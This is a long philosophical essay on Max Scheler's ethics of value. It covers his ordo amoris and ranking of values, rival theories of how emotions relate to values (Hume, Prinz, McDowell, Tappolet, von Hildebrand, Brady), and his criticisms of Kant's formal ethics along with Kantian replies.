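The marks can also conflict. An hour's conversation with a stranger on a train may satisfy someone more deeply than twenty years in a chess club, though she never expected the conversation to last. Scheler gives no rule for weighing one mark against another, because he thinks the preferring itself should settle which value is higher.

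### The order of one person's heart

In his essay, Scheler uses Augustine's phrase "ordo amoris" in two senses. In the descriptive sense, it is the order in which someone actually loves and hates things. In the normative sense, it is the order in which things deserve love, and he holds that this order would remain even if human beings disappeared. A person loves correctly insofar as the descriptive order matches the normative one.

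Scheler thought that the actual order of a person's loves reveals more about her than anything she knows or decides. Frings (1972), in *The "ordo amoris" in Max Scheler*, translates the central sentence: "Whoever grasps the ordo amoris of a man, has hold of man himself." Scheler compares this order to the formula of a crystal, and to a house that a person carries with her and through whose windows she sees everything. If she moves to another city, new people and things will surround her, but the same kinds will attract and repel her.

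The order of a person's loves and hates also shapes what Scheler calls their fate. Suppose a man has lent money to three friends in ten years, and each of them has disappeared with it. The circumstances differed each time, and he could not have foreseen any of the losses. Looking back, he can see a pattern that fits him and would not fit his cautious brother. Scheler says that people don't choose their fate but can recognise it, resist it and even change it, though only with the help of people who don't share it.

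Fate differs from *vocation*, the task that belongs to one person alone. Rodríguez Duplá (2020), in *Scheler’s theory of personal identity and its Romantic origin*, connects vocation with Scheler's claim that every human being has an "individual value-essence", and traces the idea to Romanticism. A person can be wrong about her vocation, and a friend may understand it better than she does. She cannot write it down as a rule, and she learns what it is mainly by noticing when she has gone against it. A gifted nurse who takes an office job, for example, might feel month after month that she is in the wrong place. Scheler compares this to the way theologians describe God only by saying what he is not.

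According to Scheler, discovering a vocation requires genuine self-love, which he distinguishes from selfishness. A selfish person sees everything, herself included, in terms of how it makes her feel. Someone with genuine self-love sees herself as if through the eyes of God, and loves only what could stand up to that gaze. Scheler calls the conflict tragic when a person recognises her vocation but her fate prevents her from following it.

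The idea of vocation explains why two good people can live very differently, and why it might be wrong for one of them to copy the other. But the nurse's discomfort could come from a missed vocation, a bad manager, a longer commute or a fear of change, and Scheler offers little help in telling these causes apart.

Scheler describes several ways love can be out of order. A father may treat his son's football career as the one thing that gives life meaning. Scheler calls this infatuation. He thinks everyone has a place in their heart for something absolute, and that the father has made an idol of a finite good by letting it take over this place. An editor who would rather have her writers like her than tell them the truth ranks two real goods wrongly. And someone may love a friend with the right kind of love but know only his jokes, so that his love responds to only part of who the friend is.

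Scheler thinks that no individual or people can feel every value, so a narrow range of love is not in itself a disorder. Someone who has never been able to enjoy music, for example, isn't infatuated with anything. A narrow range becomes a disorder when a person closes herself to values within her reach. The sign of infatuation is that she no longer senses that there might be anything to love beyond what she already loves, and she begins to recover when she feels that something is missing.

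Scheler also gave heredity a large role in forming a person's order of love. He suggested that a man who falls in love with women who resemble his mother may simply have inherited his father's taste, but admitted that he could not yet demonstrate this. He denied that people are born with ideas of the things they will love, that experience alone forms their loves, and that every kind of love is a disguised form of a single drive, which he took to be Freud's view. The manuscript breaks off soon after this discussion, before the classification of disorders he had promised.

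### Objections to the ranking

Many readers have suspected that Scheler ranked the holy highest because he was a Catholic at the time. Kelly's *The phenomenology of love and hate* presents Scheler's ethics as resting on the love of persons in and through the love of God. Scheler himself wrote in a note to "Ordo Amoris" that the idea of a correct order of love doesn't depend on whether God exists. In 1926, after he had moved away from the Church, he wrote in a new preface to *Formalism* that his change in religious views had not affected the book's ethics.

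Most of the ranking holds without God, since an atheist can agree that justice is higher than comfort. The top of the ranking is harder to separate from theology. In the same essay, Scheler argues that no finite good ever satisfies love completely, so love demands an infinite good, which only God can be. He compares love to counting, in which we can always go on to the next number. But the comparison weakens his argument, because counting can go on forever without ever reaching an infinite number. If love is endless in the same way, it needs only that there is always something more to love, not an infinite good.

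Critics can also point out that the ranking, which Scheler published in Germany between 1913 and 1916, reflects its period. Many German intellectuals of the time looked down on commerce and usefulness and admired what was noble and vigorous. In 1915 Scheler himself published *The Genius of War and the German War*, which celebrated war as a source of spiritual renewal. The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, but it is a reason to check whether people from other times and places rank values in the same way.

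Scheler thought that every people and period is more open to some values than to others, and that only humanity as a whole could feel them all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a cow has a different value for a Hindu than for a rancher, but for Scheler this does not affect whether the holy ranks above the vital. His position is consistent, but it makes the ranking very hard to test, because disagreement about a particular good doesn't count against it and he attributes disagreement about the order of the ranks to a disordered heart.

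In a 1971 paper, Kolnai objected that the ranking is too rigid. According to Vendrell Ferran, he thought that Scheler separates aspects of life that usually come mixed together, and overrates some layers of value at the expense of others. When Nadia and Tomas cook for each other on Fridays, for example, the food is part of their friendship, and it would be strange to ask which of the two they should give up. A ranking of values also does not determine what people should do. A violinist who sells her instrument to pay for her child's medicine gives up beauty for health, and few people would say that she has her values in the wrong order. Scheler can answer that he ranks kinds of value and not particular choices, which also depend on how urgent a need is and whom it concerns. But the ranking then offers much less guidance on how to live.

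The most serious complaint is that Scheler never proves the ranking. He thought the demand for proof was misguided. Astronomers would never have discovered the order in the night sky if people had dismissed the points of light as their own sensations, like a stomach ache. In his view, modern people have dismissed their feelings in this way and have never looked for an order in them.

This is a good reason to look for the order, but not to think that he found it. People can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by going outside to watch, but they have no similar way to check Scheler's order. He has a better reply in Pascal's point that proofs have to start somewhere. Kant, too, begins by expecting his readers to grant that only a good will is good without limitation. The strength of this reply depends on how many people would grant Scheler's starting points after careful thought.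 Most would probably agree that health matters more than a pleasant taste, but far fewer would agree that the holy is higher than the beautiful, or that anything is holy at all.

Scheler did not want to leave moral disagreements to individual conscience. He complained that "freedom of conscience", as people usually understood it, meant giving up on moral judgment, and asked whether anyone would claim a similar freedom in mathematics. But Scheler could only ask a dissenter to try to feel the value again, because he had no equivalent of the faulty line that a mathematician can point to in a proof.

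## Do feelings make values, perceive them or answer to them?

Philosophers who agree with Scheler that nobody could understand values without understanding feelings still disagree about what feelings do. Ruth's indignation at the mocking manager may help to make his conduct bad, as Hume would suggest. It may be her way of perceiving that the conduct is bad, a view now popular among philosophers of emotion. Or she may have noticed the cruelty first and then responded with indignation, as Scheler and later Dietrich von Hildebrand held.

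### Hume, Prinz and values that feelings make

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that if wrongness were a relation that reason could detect, it would be present wherever that relation was. He gave the example of an acorn that falls from an oak and grows into a sapling, which eventually grows taller than the oak and kills it. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a murderer has to the parent he kills, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume considered the objection that the murderer chose to kill. He replied that the choice is only the cause of the death, and that the relation is the same whatever causes it. Hume's argument won't trouble a Kantian, who looks for wrongness in the principle a person acts on, because a sapling doesn't act on any principle.

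Hume has a better argument in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Euclid described every property of the circle but never mentioned its beauty. Hume argues that beauty is an effect the circle has on a mind capable of such feelings, rather than one of the circle's properties. He says the same about moral judgment. We need reason to establish the facts, for example that Oedipus did not know the man he killed was his father, whereas Nero knew he was having his mother killed. Once we have all the facts, there is nothing left to reason about, and we blame Nero because of what we then feel. Hume says that sentiment, by colouring things in this way, "raises in a manner a new creation".

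Scheler could accept the point about Euclid, but he took beauty and charm to be further qualities of things that people can perceive only by feeling. Hume's explanation is simpler because it needs only neutral facts and human feelings, which everyone already believes in. Scheler's better matches people's experience, since they take themselves to be disapproving of something in the murder.

Jesse Prinz defended a modern version of Hume's view in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He uses "sentiment" for a lasting disposition to have certain emotions. A person with a sentiment against stealing tends to feel guilty if she steals and angry if someone else does. According to Prinz, an action is wrong relative to a person if she has such a sentiment against it. Wrongness depends on this disposition rather than on a passing feeling, so Ruth could be too tired to feel indignant and still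 disapprove of mockery. Prinz accepts that the same mockery could be wrong relative to Ruth but not relative to the manager.

Hume hoped to avoid that result, because he expected people who took up the general point of view to feel much the same. Prinz thinks sentiments vary too much between cultures for that. His theory explains moral disagreement easily but has trouble with moral self-criticism. Suppose the manager becomes ashamed of how he used to treat junior staff. He will say he was wrong all along, not that he has acquired a new sentiment. Prinz can agree that the old conduct is wrong relative to the manager's present sentiments. But if the manager had grown harsher instead, his earlier kindness might have become wrong relative to his sentiments in the same way, and we would not call that a discovery.

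### Colours and jokes

In the 1980s John McDowell and David Wiggins denied that feelings must either make values or have nothing to do with them. Hume had compared vice to colours, which he believed the science of his day had shown to exist only in the mind. McDowell kept the comparison in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985) but drew the opposite conclusion. Nobody can fully understand a tomato's redness without knowing how red things look. Yet the tomato is red even in a dark cupboard, and someone who sees it under a green lamp may be wrong about its colour. People can therefore discover a quality that they can fully understand only through their own experience.

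McDowell thought the comparison between values and colours failed in one respect. A thing is red if it would look red to normal people in good light, but it isn't fearsome just because it would frighten them. It has to merit their fear, and house spiders, for example, frighten plenty of people without meriting it.

In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), Wiggins suggested that a quality and the response to it can develop together. Small children laugh at almost anything. As they hear more jokes and talk about them, they tire of some and come to enjoy others, and their idea of what is funny changes along with their sense of humour. On his view, we can't explain either amusement or what it is to be funny without mentioning the other. He admitted that this is circular but thought it harmless, because he was not trying to define either term.

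Wiggins and McDowell have more difficulty saying whose sensibility counts. Bullies could spend years refining their enjoyment of mockery, learning to appreciate finer points of timing. Wiggins and McDowell would presumably deny that this made the bullies better judges of how to treat people, but they could defend that verdict only by relying on some other trained sensibility. Scheler can't prove the bullies wrong either, but he can at least say that the mockery is cruel regardless of how anyone has learned to feel, which is what most people mean when they condemn it.

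### An emotion that fits but is wrong to feel

If things can merit emotions, perhaps we can define their value by the emotions they merit. On a *fitting-attitude analysis*, to be admirable is to be something it is fitting to admire. Brentano gave an early example when he defined the good as what it is correct to love. The analysis ties values to feelings without requiring extra qualities or implying that whatever people happen to feel is right.

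But not every reason for having an emotion shows that it fits. Suppose a demon will torture people's children unless the parents admire him. The parents have an excellent reason to admire him, but he isn't admirable. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson discussed more ordinary cases in "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000). A joke may be funny even if it is so cruel that it would be wrong to laugh at it. It may be mean to envy a friend's success even if that success is enviable. D'Arms and Jacobson call it a fallacy to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit just because it would be wrong to feel it. So the two people who laughed in Ruth's meeting may have been right that the manager's imitation was funny, but wrong to laugh at it.

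For D'Arms and Jacobson, amusement fits a joke if the joke is funny. This solves the problem of the demon. But defining the funny as what it is fitting to be amused by is then circular, unless there is an independent account of fit. Philosophers have proposed several, but none is generally accepted. D'Arms and Jacobson's warning holds even if that definition fails, and it applies to Scheler's followers too. A person who feels guilty about enjoying the imitation has learned that she ought not to have enjoyed it, not that her amusement misrepresented it.

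### Emotions as perceptions

According to the *perceptual theory*, emotions can be accurate because they are a way of perceiving. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* explains that, on this theory, a hiker's awe is itself her perception of the mountains' sublimity, not a feeling that follows the perception.

In "The Authority of Affect" (2001), Mark Johnston argued that affect discloses how appealing or repellent things are, and that this makes people's desires intelligible to them. If a peach looks delicious to someone, she understands why she wants it. She would not if she merely found her hand moving towards it. Sabine Döring applied a similar idea to emotions in "Seeing What to Do" (2007), where she described them as affective perceptions that can give people reasons to act.

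The fullest defence of the theory comes from Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*. She argues by analogy, listing features that emotions share with seeing and hearing:

- There is something it is like to be afraid, as there is something it is like to see blue.
- Nobody can decide to feel fear on the spot, any more than she can decide to see snow as orange.
- Events in the world usually set emotions off, as when a huge dog runs at someone.
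- People criticise fear of a harmless spider as mistaken, which suggests that the fear represents the spider as fearsome.
- Emotions come in fine degrees that can match the degrees of a value. Intense fear may suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow.

Emotions can also persist against a person's judgment, and philosophers call such emotions *recalcitrant*. Hume described a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles although he knows that the cage will hold. This resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. Döring concluded that recalcitrant emotions conflict with judgments without contradicting them. Tappolet adds that the emotion is sometimes right. A woman who has told herself that a dark street is safe may still be frightened, with good reason.

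Recalcitrance is good evidence against the older theory that emotions are judgments. If they were, the man in the cage would believe both that he is safe and that he isn't. Infants and animals are also evidence against the theory. A baby can be afraid without having the concept of danger, just as it can see blue without the concept of blue.

The analogy gives less support to the claim that emotions make people aware of values. A prejudiced man's fear of a foreign neighbour is also vivid, involuntary and hard to argue away, and the neighbour's arrival sets it off. Hume could accept nearly everything on Tappolet's list and still say that people project values onto the world through their feelings. He has more trouble explaining why people criticise some fears as mistaken, but he can say that the critics speak from a more general point of view.

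### Where emotions differ from the senses

Tappolet discusses several differences between emotions and sensory perception. People have eyes and ears but no organ for perceiving values. Someone has to see, hear, remember or imagine a dog before she can be afraid of it. Emotions feel pleasant or unpleasant and prompt people to act, while merely seeing a poppy usually does neither. A person's plans and moods affect how she feels about rain much more than whether she sees it. When people describe seeing a wolf, they talk about the wolf, but when they describe their fear, they also mention their pounding heart.

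Her general answer is that these differences separate emotions from *sensory* perception, and that perception is a broader category. People perceive the position of their own limbs without anything normally called a sense organ. If perceiving is just being aware of things and their qualities, emotions can qualify. She doesn't mind if critics prefer to call them "quasi-perceptions". That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether emotions make people aware of values, which is what her opponents dispute.

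Whiting, in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, denies that they are. Someone who perceives a thing must perceive it in some particular manner, such as by sight or smell, and Whiting argues that people could not perceive values through any of the five senses or through feeling. Yip (2025) replies in *Honing the Haptics of the Heart* by comparing emotion with touch instead of sight. When someone runs a finger along sandpaper, she feels the roughness by feeling something happen to her finger. In the same way, a pounding heart might be part of how a person becomes aware of a threat. The comparison answers the objection that emotions draw attention to the person who has them, but it doesn't show that there are values for emotions to perceive.

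Recalcitrant emotions raise a different problem. Bennett Helm pointed out that a person isn't irrational when a straight stick looks bent to her in water, but that we do think there is something irrational about fearing a spider one knows to be harmless. Michael Brady once suggested that such a fear wastes attention by the person's own standards, because she keeps checking on something she has already judged safe. Tappolet replies that this doesn't hold for every emotion. Someone slightly disgusted by a tiny bug in her salad will probably look away from it, so she wastes no attention.

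Tappolet's explanation is that people can change their emotional dispositions but can do very little about their eyesight. Even animals learn some of their fears. Young rhesus monkeys seem to be born ready to fear snakes, but they start to fear them only after seeing other monkeys react with fear. People can change their fears as adults, through therapy or by moving somewhere new, so calling a fear irrational is partly a demand to work on it. Yip similarly holds that children learn to regulate their emotions together with the people around them, and that this is how adult emotions become answerable to reasons. Tappolet explains why criticising a phobia is worthwhile, but the criticism seems to be about the fear someone has now as well as the disposition behind it. The man in the cage, however, is a problem for Helm, because few people would call him irrational for trembling, and a man who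 felt nothing at that height might be worse off in other situations.

If culture and upbringing shape emotions this much, we may wonder how well emotions track values. Ronald de Sousa, who compared emotion with perception before Tappolet did, thought people learn their emotions from typical situations early in life. *Max Scheler und Ronald De Sousa über Werte und Gefühle* (2025) connects this idea with Scheler's belief that each society has a historically evolved ethos, and asks whether an objective ranking of values is still possible. Training alone does not make a response unreliable, since people also need training to read an X-ray. But radiologists can check their readings against what surgeons find.

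Reliability is a particular problem for Tappolet. Prinz, who also calls emotions perceptions, thinks they represent such things as danger and loss by reliably indicating them. Tappolet objects that emotions misfire "more often than not", since people fear many innocuous things and are angry with many people who have done nothing offensive. She claims that an emotion gives a person some justification for the matching belief unless that person has reason to doubt it, and she stresses that this is a modest status. But if emotions are wrong more often than right, it is hard to see why an emotion should justify even a tentative belief, and anyone who accepted her estimate would already have a reason for doubt.

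### Emotions as answers

Dietrich von Hildebrand (1889–1977), an early student of Husserl's, thought it was a mistake to class emotions with perceptions. Müller (2019), in *Dietrich von Hildebrand*, explains that von Hildebrand divided experiences into those in which people take something in and those in which they take a position on it. When someone looks at a landscape, everything she is aware of is in front of her. If she is also glad about it, there is something in her too, since she can be full of joy in a way that she can't be full of seeing. Her joy is also directed at the landscape, as a response to something about it.

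Von Hildebrand distinguished two kinds of importance that an emotion can respond to. He called something *subjectively satisfying* if it matters to someone because of what she wants, as making money on a deal does if she wants to be well off. Saving a stranger's life matters in itself, whatever anyone wants, and he reserved the word *value* for this kind of importance. People are tempted to respond to what satisfies them, but they owe a fitting response to what has value. Someone who is delighted that a stranger has survived is not thinking about her own interests, and von Hildebrand thought her delight was itself valuable.

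Like Kant, von Hildebrand distinguishes what binds a person from what merely attracts her, but he thinks that emotions can fall on the binding side and can even have moral worth. This seems to conflict with the fact that nobody can feel joy at will. He answered that people are free to endorse or disown what they feel. Suppose a man is pleased at a rival's recovery from illness but also a little disappointed. He can endorse the pleasure and disown the disappointment, even if he can't get rid of it. In von Hildebrand's view, endorsing the pleasure makes it his own in the way that moral worth requires. This gives the sympathetic philanthropist a way to earn the moral credit that Kant denied him.

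Müller developed this idea into his own theory, which he defends in *Emotion as Position-Taking* (2018). On his account, someone who feels an emotion approves or disapproves of something by feeling good or bad about it, and he ties this to what she cares about. If she has left photographs on the porch and is afraid of an approaching storm, the storm is bad because it threatens something she is attached to. Von Hildebrand would have said that at least some values hold whatever anyone cares about, so one can think of emotions as responses, as Müller does, without adopting von Hildebrand's view of values. Surprise is harder for Müller's theory to explain, because it need not feel good or bad. He denies that surprise is an emotion, arguing that a person who was only ever surprised would hardly have an emotional life.

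Olivier Massin defends a related "reactive" theory, which he distinguishes from the perceptual theory and from the view that emotions are evaluative attitudes. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, who developed the attitude view in *The Emotions* (2012), compare emotions with beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true, but her belief is about the rain and not about truth. In the same way, someone who is afraid of a dog takes it to be dangerous, but her fear is about the dog and not about danger. She takes it to be dangerous by having a certain attitude to it, which she experiences as her body's readiness to keep the dog away. This explains how a baby can be afraid without any idea of danger.

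### Asking for reasons

Philosophers who think that emotions answer to values rely mainly on the fact that people have reasons for their emotions. If Maria is afraid of an approaching motorbike, we can ask her why and expect her to mention something that makes the fear reasonable. If we ask why she sees the motorbike, she can only say that it is in front of her and her eyes are open. Müller observes that noticing, detecting and discovering are like seeing in this respect, and he concludes that emotions can't be any of them.

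He then argues that the reason for an emotion is always the value its object seems to have. He says it makes no sense to describe Maria as afraid of the motorbike but not because it seems at all threatening to her. So the motorbike must seem threatening before she is afraid. If it really is a threat, she is already aware of this and can't discover it by being afraid. If it isn't, there is no threat for her to discover.

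Each step is open to question. We do sometimes ask people why they see what they see. A radiologist who sees a fracture in an X-ray can point to a faint line, although she may have seen the fracture without any inference. A critic can answer that the radiologist is giving reasons for her diagnosis, not for her visual experience. But then Maria may likewise be giving reasons for thinking the motorbike dangerous.

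The sentence about Maria would also sound odd if being afraid of a motorbike were one way for it to seem threatening, which is a simpler explanation. It would be just as odd to say that a wall looks red to her although it doesn't seem at all red, and nobody concludes from this that the wall seems red first and looks red afterwards.

The reason for an emotion need not be a value either. Tappolet says that a dog's sharp teeth and short temper are reasons to fear it, because whether a dog is fearsome depends on such features. Deonna and Teroni also think that awareness of such features can justify fear without an earlier awareness of danger. And even someone who notices a danger first might become aware of it again in another way, just as a man who reads that his kitchen alarm has gone off can then learn of the same fire by smelling smoke.

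The argument from reasons therefore shows that emotions are less like simple seeing than some of their defenders have suggested, but not that awareness of a value must come before the emotion. The woman who was numb at her brother's funeral is better evidence for the second claim, since she knew what she had lost without feeling the matching grief.

Brady made a different objection, based on how we ask for reasons. If someone says there is a poppy in the garden and gives as her reason that she can see it, we normally don't ask for another. If she says Sarah is admirable and gives as her reason that she admires her, we still want to know what is admirable about Sarah. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Brady concluded that emotions prompt people to look for reasons for their evaluative beliefs but do not supply those reasons. Ruth's indignation keeps her mind on the meeting, and she begins to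 ask whether the colleague had agreed to the reading and whether the manager treats everyone like this. Once she has the answers, they justify her verdict, and she no longer needs to mention her indignation.

Brady's account fits the way thoughtful people treat a strong emotion. But as Tappolet points out, people who disagree will naturally discuss a thing's features, just as someone might point out of the window to convince a friend that it is raining. And Ruth may have to act before she has finished looking for reasons. *The Perceptual Model* (2025) argues that an emotion can give a person a genuine reason for the resulting belief, and distinguishes reasons that exist from reasons someone possesses. The colleague's humiliation counts against the reading whether or not anyone notices. Ruth may come to possess this reason by being indignant, even if she can't yet spell it out. That gives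 emotion a larger role than Brady allows, but it requires Ruth's indignation to put her in touch with the humiliation rather than merely coincide with it.

### Scheler's reply and its price

Scheler can grant that people have emotions for reasons, because he distinguished feeling a value from the emotion that follows. Ruth can cite the cruelty she felt as her reason for being indignant, but she can no more give a reason for feeling the cruelty than for seeing the manager. Scheler avoids the main objection to the perceptual theory while keeping its claim that people become aware of values by feeling. In *Is the Perceptual Model of Emotions Still a Good Competitor?*, De Monticelli also defends the view that feeling is a perception of the value-qualities of things.

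Vendrell Ferran (2021), in *Feeling as Consciousness of Value*, gives several reasons for the distinction. The same good quality can arouse admiration in one person and envy in another. Someone can feel that a decision is unfair without becoming indignant. Deep grief may keep a person from taking in the value of good news, so an emotion can prevent awareness of value. Indignation lasts for a while and may flare up and die down, whereas a person feels an unfairness all at once, in the way she notices or realises something. Vendrell Ferran counts Johnston as closer to this view than to the perceptual theory of emotions, because he thinks emotions typically arise after someone has been drawn to a thing or repelled by it.

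The envy example is weaker than the others, since a defender of the perceptual theory can say that envy and admiration pick out different aspects of the same success. The example of the unfair decision is open to the same doubt as the example of numbness at the funeral, since the person may only judge the decision to be unfair.

Critics have found the feeling of value mysterious, and Deonna and Teroni suspect that philosophers invented it to suit a theory. When people who are indignant about a decision examine their own minds, they find indignation but no separate feeling of unfairness just before it. Vendrell Ferran replies that the feeling is too brief to catch and that the emotion soon masks it, but that people can identify it afterwards, when they say they were indignant because they felt the unfairness. Her reply explains why people might overlook such a feeling if they had it. But they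 would say the same thing if they had quickly judged the decision to be unfair, so their descriptions don't favour feeling over judgment.

She also argues that the awareness must be affective because affective states present things as good or bad, while ordinary perception does not. A Kantian will reply that judgments do this too. Vendrell Ferran answers that a person can judge an interruption rude, because she has learned that interrupting is rude, without experiencing it as rude. Most readers will recognise this difference, but the missing element could be slight annoyance, in which case an emotion would be supplying the experience.

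Scheler also can't use some of the evidence for the perceptual theory, because the similarities Tappolet lists are between perception and emotions rather than feeling. Someone may fear a spider she knows is harmless. Vendrell Ferran uses "feeling" as a success term, so a person can't feel a danger that isn't there. The frightened person must then be in some other state, in which she only seems to feel a danger, and Scheler's followers have to explain how this state differs from fear.

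Velázquez, Vendrell Ferran and Hausen disagree about how separate feeling a value is from having an emotion. Velázquez maintains that the feeling never occurs without an emotional response, which conflicts with Vendrell Ferran's example of feeling unfairness without indignation. Hausen, in *Affektives Erfassen von Bedeutsamkeit*, rejects Scheler's sharp division and argues that feeling a value shades gradually into emotion. This makes the feeling less mysterious, since it would be a faint version of the emotions everyone knows. But if one shades into the other, people can ask for reasons for both, and Scheler's answer to the argument from reasons no longer works.

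## Scheler's objections to Kant and the Kantian replies

Even if people become aware of values by feeling, Kant may still have been right that morality cannot rest on them. Scheler took this possibility seriously. *Experiência material dos valores e sua apreensão na fenomenologia axiológica* (Kahlmeyer-Mertens, 2020) quotes a preface in which Scheler called Kant's ethics the most perfect that any modern philosopher had produced. Elsewhere in *Formalism*, he called it a "colossus of steel and bronze" that blocked the way to a theory of moral values.

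### Where Scheler agrees with Kant

Scheler thought Kant had refuted every ethics based on goods, purposes or success. Suppose people define a good action as one that strengthens their state. If the state collapses, they lose their standard of right and wrong. While it lasts, they can't judge whether it deserves to be strong, because its strength is their standard. Purposes can also be bad, so we would first have to know what makes one good. Success depends partly on luck, and a surgeon who operates carefully but loses the patient has not acted worse than if the patient had lived.

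Kant concluded that ethics must be purely formal. Scheler thought this followed only if one made eight further assumptions, which Murphy (2016), in *Scheler's ethics and the problem of normativity*, quotes in full. Some of them concern knowledge. According to Scheler, Kant assumed that any ethics with content

1. has to rest on goods or purposes, and
2. is valid only as a generalisation from experience.

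Others concern pleasure and egoism. Kant supposedly assumed that such an ethics

3. comes down to the pursuit of pleasure, and
4. traces all evaluation back to natural human selfishness.

The rest concern the will, autonomy and dignity. On these assumptions, an ethics with content

5. judges people by their success and not by their basic moral attitude,
6. looks only at whether actions conform to a rule, and not at the will behind them,
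7. subjects people to a law that is not their own, and
8. makes them servants of their own states or of things outside them, so that it cannot account for their dignity.

Calling all of these "assumptions" is a little unfair, because Kant argued for several of them, including the claim about pleasure. Kahlmeyer-Mertens mentions a harsher complaint, that Scheler's accusations rest on misunderstandings, and associates it with the Kant scholar Otfried Höffe. Scheler said he was less interested in the historical Kant than in the idea of a formal ethics, and he thought Kant's was the best example of one. That doesn't excuse a misreading, but it means some of his objections could succeed against a formal ethics even if Kant's own view was more complicated.

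### Values are not goods

Scheler objected that Kant had moved too quickly from rejecting an ethics based on goods to rejecting one based on values. An ethics based on the value of friendship doesn't depend on whether any particular friendship survives, and it leaves people free to criticise the friendships, states and churches they happen to have. Kant's case against basing ethics on goods therefore does not apply to it.

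Kant had another argument that does, although he never drew Scheler's distinction. In the second *Critique* he admits that it seems paradoxical to explain the good by the moral law instead of the other way round. If we began with the good, he argues, we would need some way of recognising it, and without a law to go by, we could only ask whether a thing gives us pleasure. But we learn what gives us pleasure from experience, so we would again have a principle that cannot bind everyone.

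This argument works only if a person learns nothing from feeling except how things affect her. Scheler denied this even for simple pleasures. He observed that cherries, apricots and peaches each taste good in their own way, and took this distinctive goodness to be a quality of each fruit rather than a pleasant sensation that all three produce. A Kantian can grant the differences and reply that these are just different ways of being pleased.

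Moral cases are harder for Kant. Someone appalled by torture doesn't think that a pill to stop her minding it would solve the problem. She may be wrong to think that her feeling discloses a value, but she doesn't experience it as being about her own discomfort. Given Scheler's distinction, Kant needs a better argument about feeling than the one he gave, but Scheler still has to show that feeling discloses values.

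### Content that does not come from the senses

Scheler agreed with Kant that moral principles must be a priori, but called it a "fundamental error" to identify the a priori with the formal. Murphy illustrates the point with the sum 2 + 3 = 5. The sum is a form when compared with an instance of it, such as two pens and three pens making five pens, but it is content when compared with the more general form x + y = z. We know the sum a priori in either case, so the distinction between a priori and a posteriori can't be the same as the distinction between form and content.

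For Scheler, a priori knowledge is a kind of experience in which a person grasps what something essentially is. For example, we know without inspecting any surfaces that none is red and green all over at the same time, yet this is a truth about colours, not just about the form of thought. Scheler thought we also know in this way that it is good for something of positive value to exist. He claimed that Kant missed such truths because he began by asking what *could* be given to the mind instead of looking at what is given. Kant had accepted the empiricists' view that only sensations could be given, so he had to attribute everything else to the mind's own activity.

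Kantians can answer that Kant did not confuse the distinction between formal and material with the distinction between pure and empirical. As Murphy explains, he kept the two separate and recognised a priori judgments that tell us something new. Someone who hits a drum relies on experience to know that it will make a sound, but not to know that every event has a cause. Kant connected a priori knowledge with form because he thought that people can know in advance only what their own minds contribute to experience. This would explain why what they know in this way has no exceptions. Scheler has no comparable explanation and can say only that the person sees it must be so. Many slave-owners would have said that they saw some people to be worth less than others.

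In about 1930 Moritz Schlick, a leading logical positivist, argued that the phenomenologists' examples were trivial. He thought "nothing is red and green all over" was true simply because of how we use colour words. "Cruelty is bad" may likewise be certain only because calling something cruel already implies that it is bad. A dentist who causes pain to save a tooth isn't cruel, and we seldom call any treatment cruel unless we already condemn it. The claim that the noble ranks above the agreeable isn't true by definition, but it is much easier to doubt.

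Scheler is right that a priori knowledge need not be purely formal. Kant ruled out a priori knowledge of values because of his general theory of the mind, which few philosophers now accept in full. But Scheler would have to defend each of his claims about values separately, and the most interesting ones are the least secure.

### Is Kant's moral law empty?

Hegel had accused Kant of empty formalism a century before Scheler, using one of Kant's own examples. A man holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant says the man could not will that everyone deny receiving deposits that nobody can prove were made, because people would then stop making deposits. Hegel asked what was contradictory about a world without deposits. A Kantian can reply that the man, like the maker of the false promise, wants to profit from a practice that his law would abolish. But this reply does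 not work for someone who kills a rival to get his job, because killing would still remove rivals if everyone did it.

Kant can condemn the killer more directly with another version of the moral law, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Murphy points out that Kant called this the "matter" of a maxim, as opposed to its form. The killer treats his rival as an obstacle, and the man who keeps the deposit uses the dead owner's trust to enrich himself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* Kant adds two ends that everyone ought to have, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He also lists particular duties, including gratitude, beneficence and a duty not to ridicule people. The manager broke the last of these when he read out the report in a mocking voice.

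So Kant's mature ethics is not empty. But we may ask how he knows that humanity is an end in itself. If people simply see that a rational being has this worth, Kant has admitted an a priori insight with content, the kind Scheler said his ethics lacked. Scheler also complained that Kant valued lawfulness above other things without justifying this.

Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary Kantian, tries to avoid relying on insight. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that a person who acts for reasons treats her ends as worth pursuing. Korsgaard thinks those ends are worth pursuing because they matter to someone like the person who has them, so that person has to value her own humanity. Since reasons are by nature something people can share, she has to value humanity in others too.

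A mother who wants her sick child to recover would find the first step of Korsgaard's argument strange. She thinks the recovery matters because of the child, not because she herself sets ends. The last step is also doubtful, because a selfish person can understand that his victim has reasons without treating them as his own. If the argument fails, Kantians can still take the worth of humanity as basic, which many people would find more plausible than any argument for it. Kantians who did this would be much closer to Scheler than either side usually admits. They would disagree with him mainly about whether people know this worth by reason or by feeling.

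### Husserl's criticism of Kant

Husserl had criticised Kant's ethics before Scheler published *Formalism*. In lectures at Göttingen in 1902, he imagined a being blind to feeling as some people are blind to colour. Such a being could repeat moral words, but they would mean nothing to it. Husserl therefore thought Hume was right to look for the origin of moral concepts in feeling, and Kant was wrong to exclude it. But he agreed with Kant that ethics needs a priori laws, and blamed both men for assuming that feeling could not have such laws.

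Husserl's own laws of valuing resemble the laws of logic. For example, a person who values an end has some reason to value the means to it, and someone who prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third ought to prefer the first to the third. He took from Brentano the supreme principle for action that one should do the best one can achieve. Husserl accepted that this principle is formal. In his view, nobody could learn from it what is best, any more than one could learn from logic whether it is raining. He thought Kant had expected more from a formal law than any formal law could provide. A complete ethics would also need a theory of which things are valuable, and Husserl never worked one out in comparable detail.

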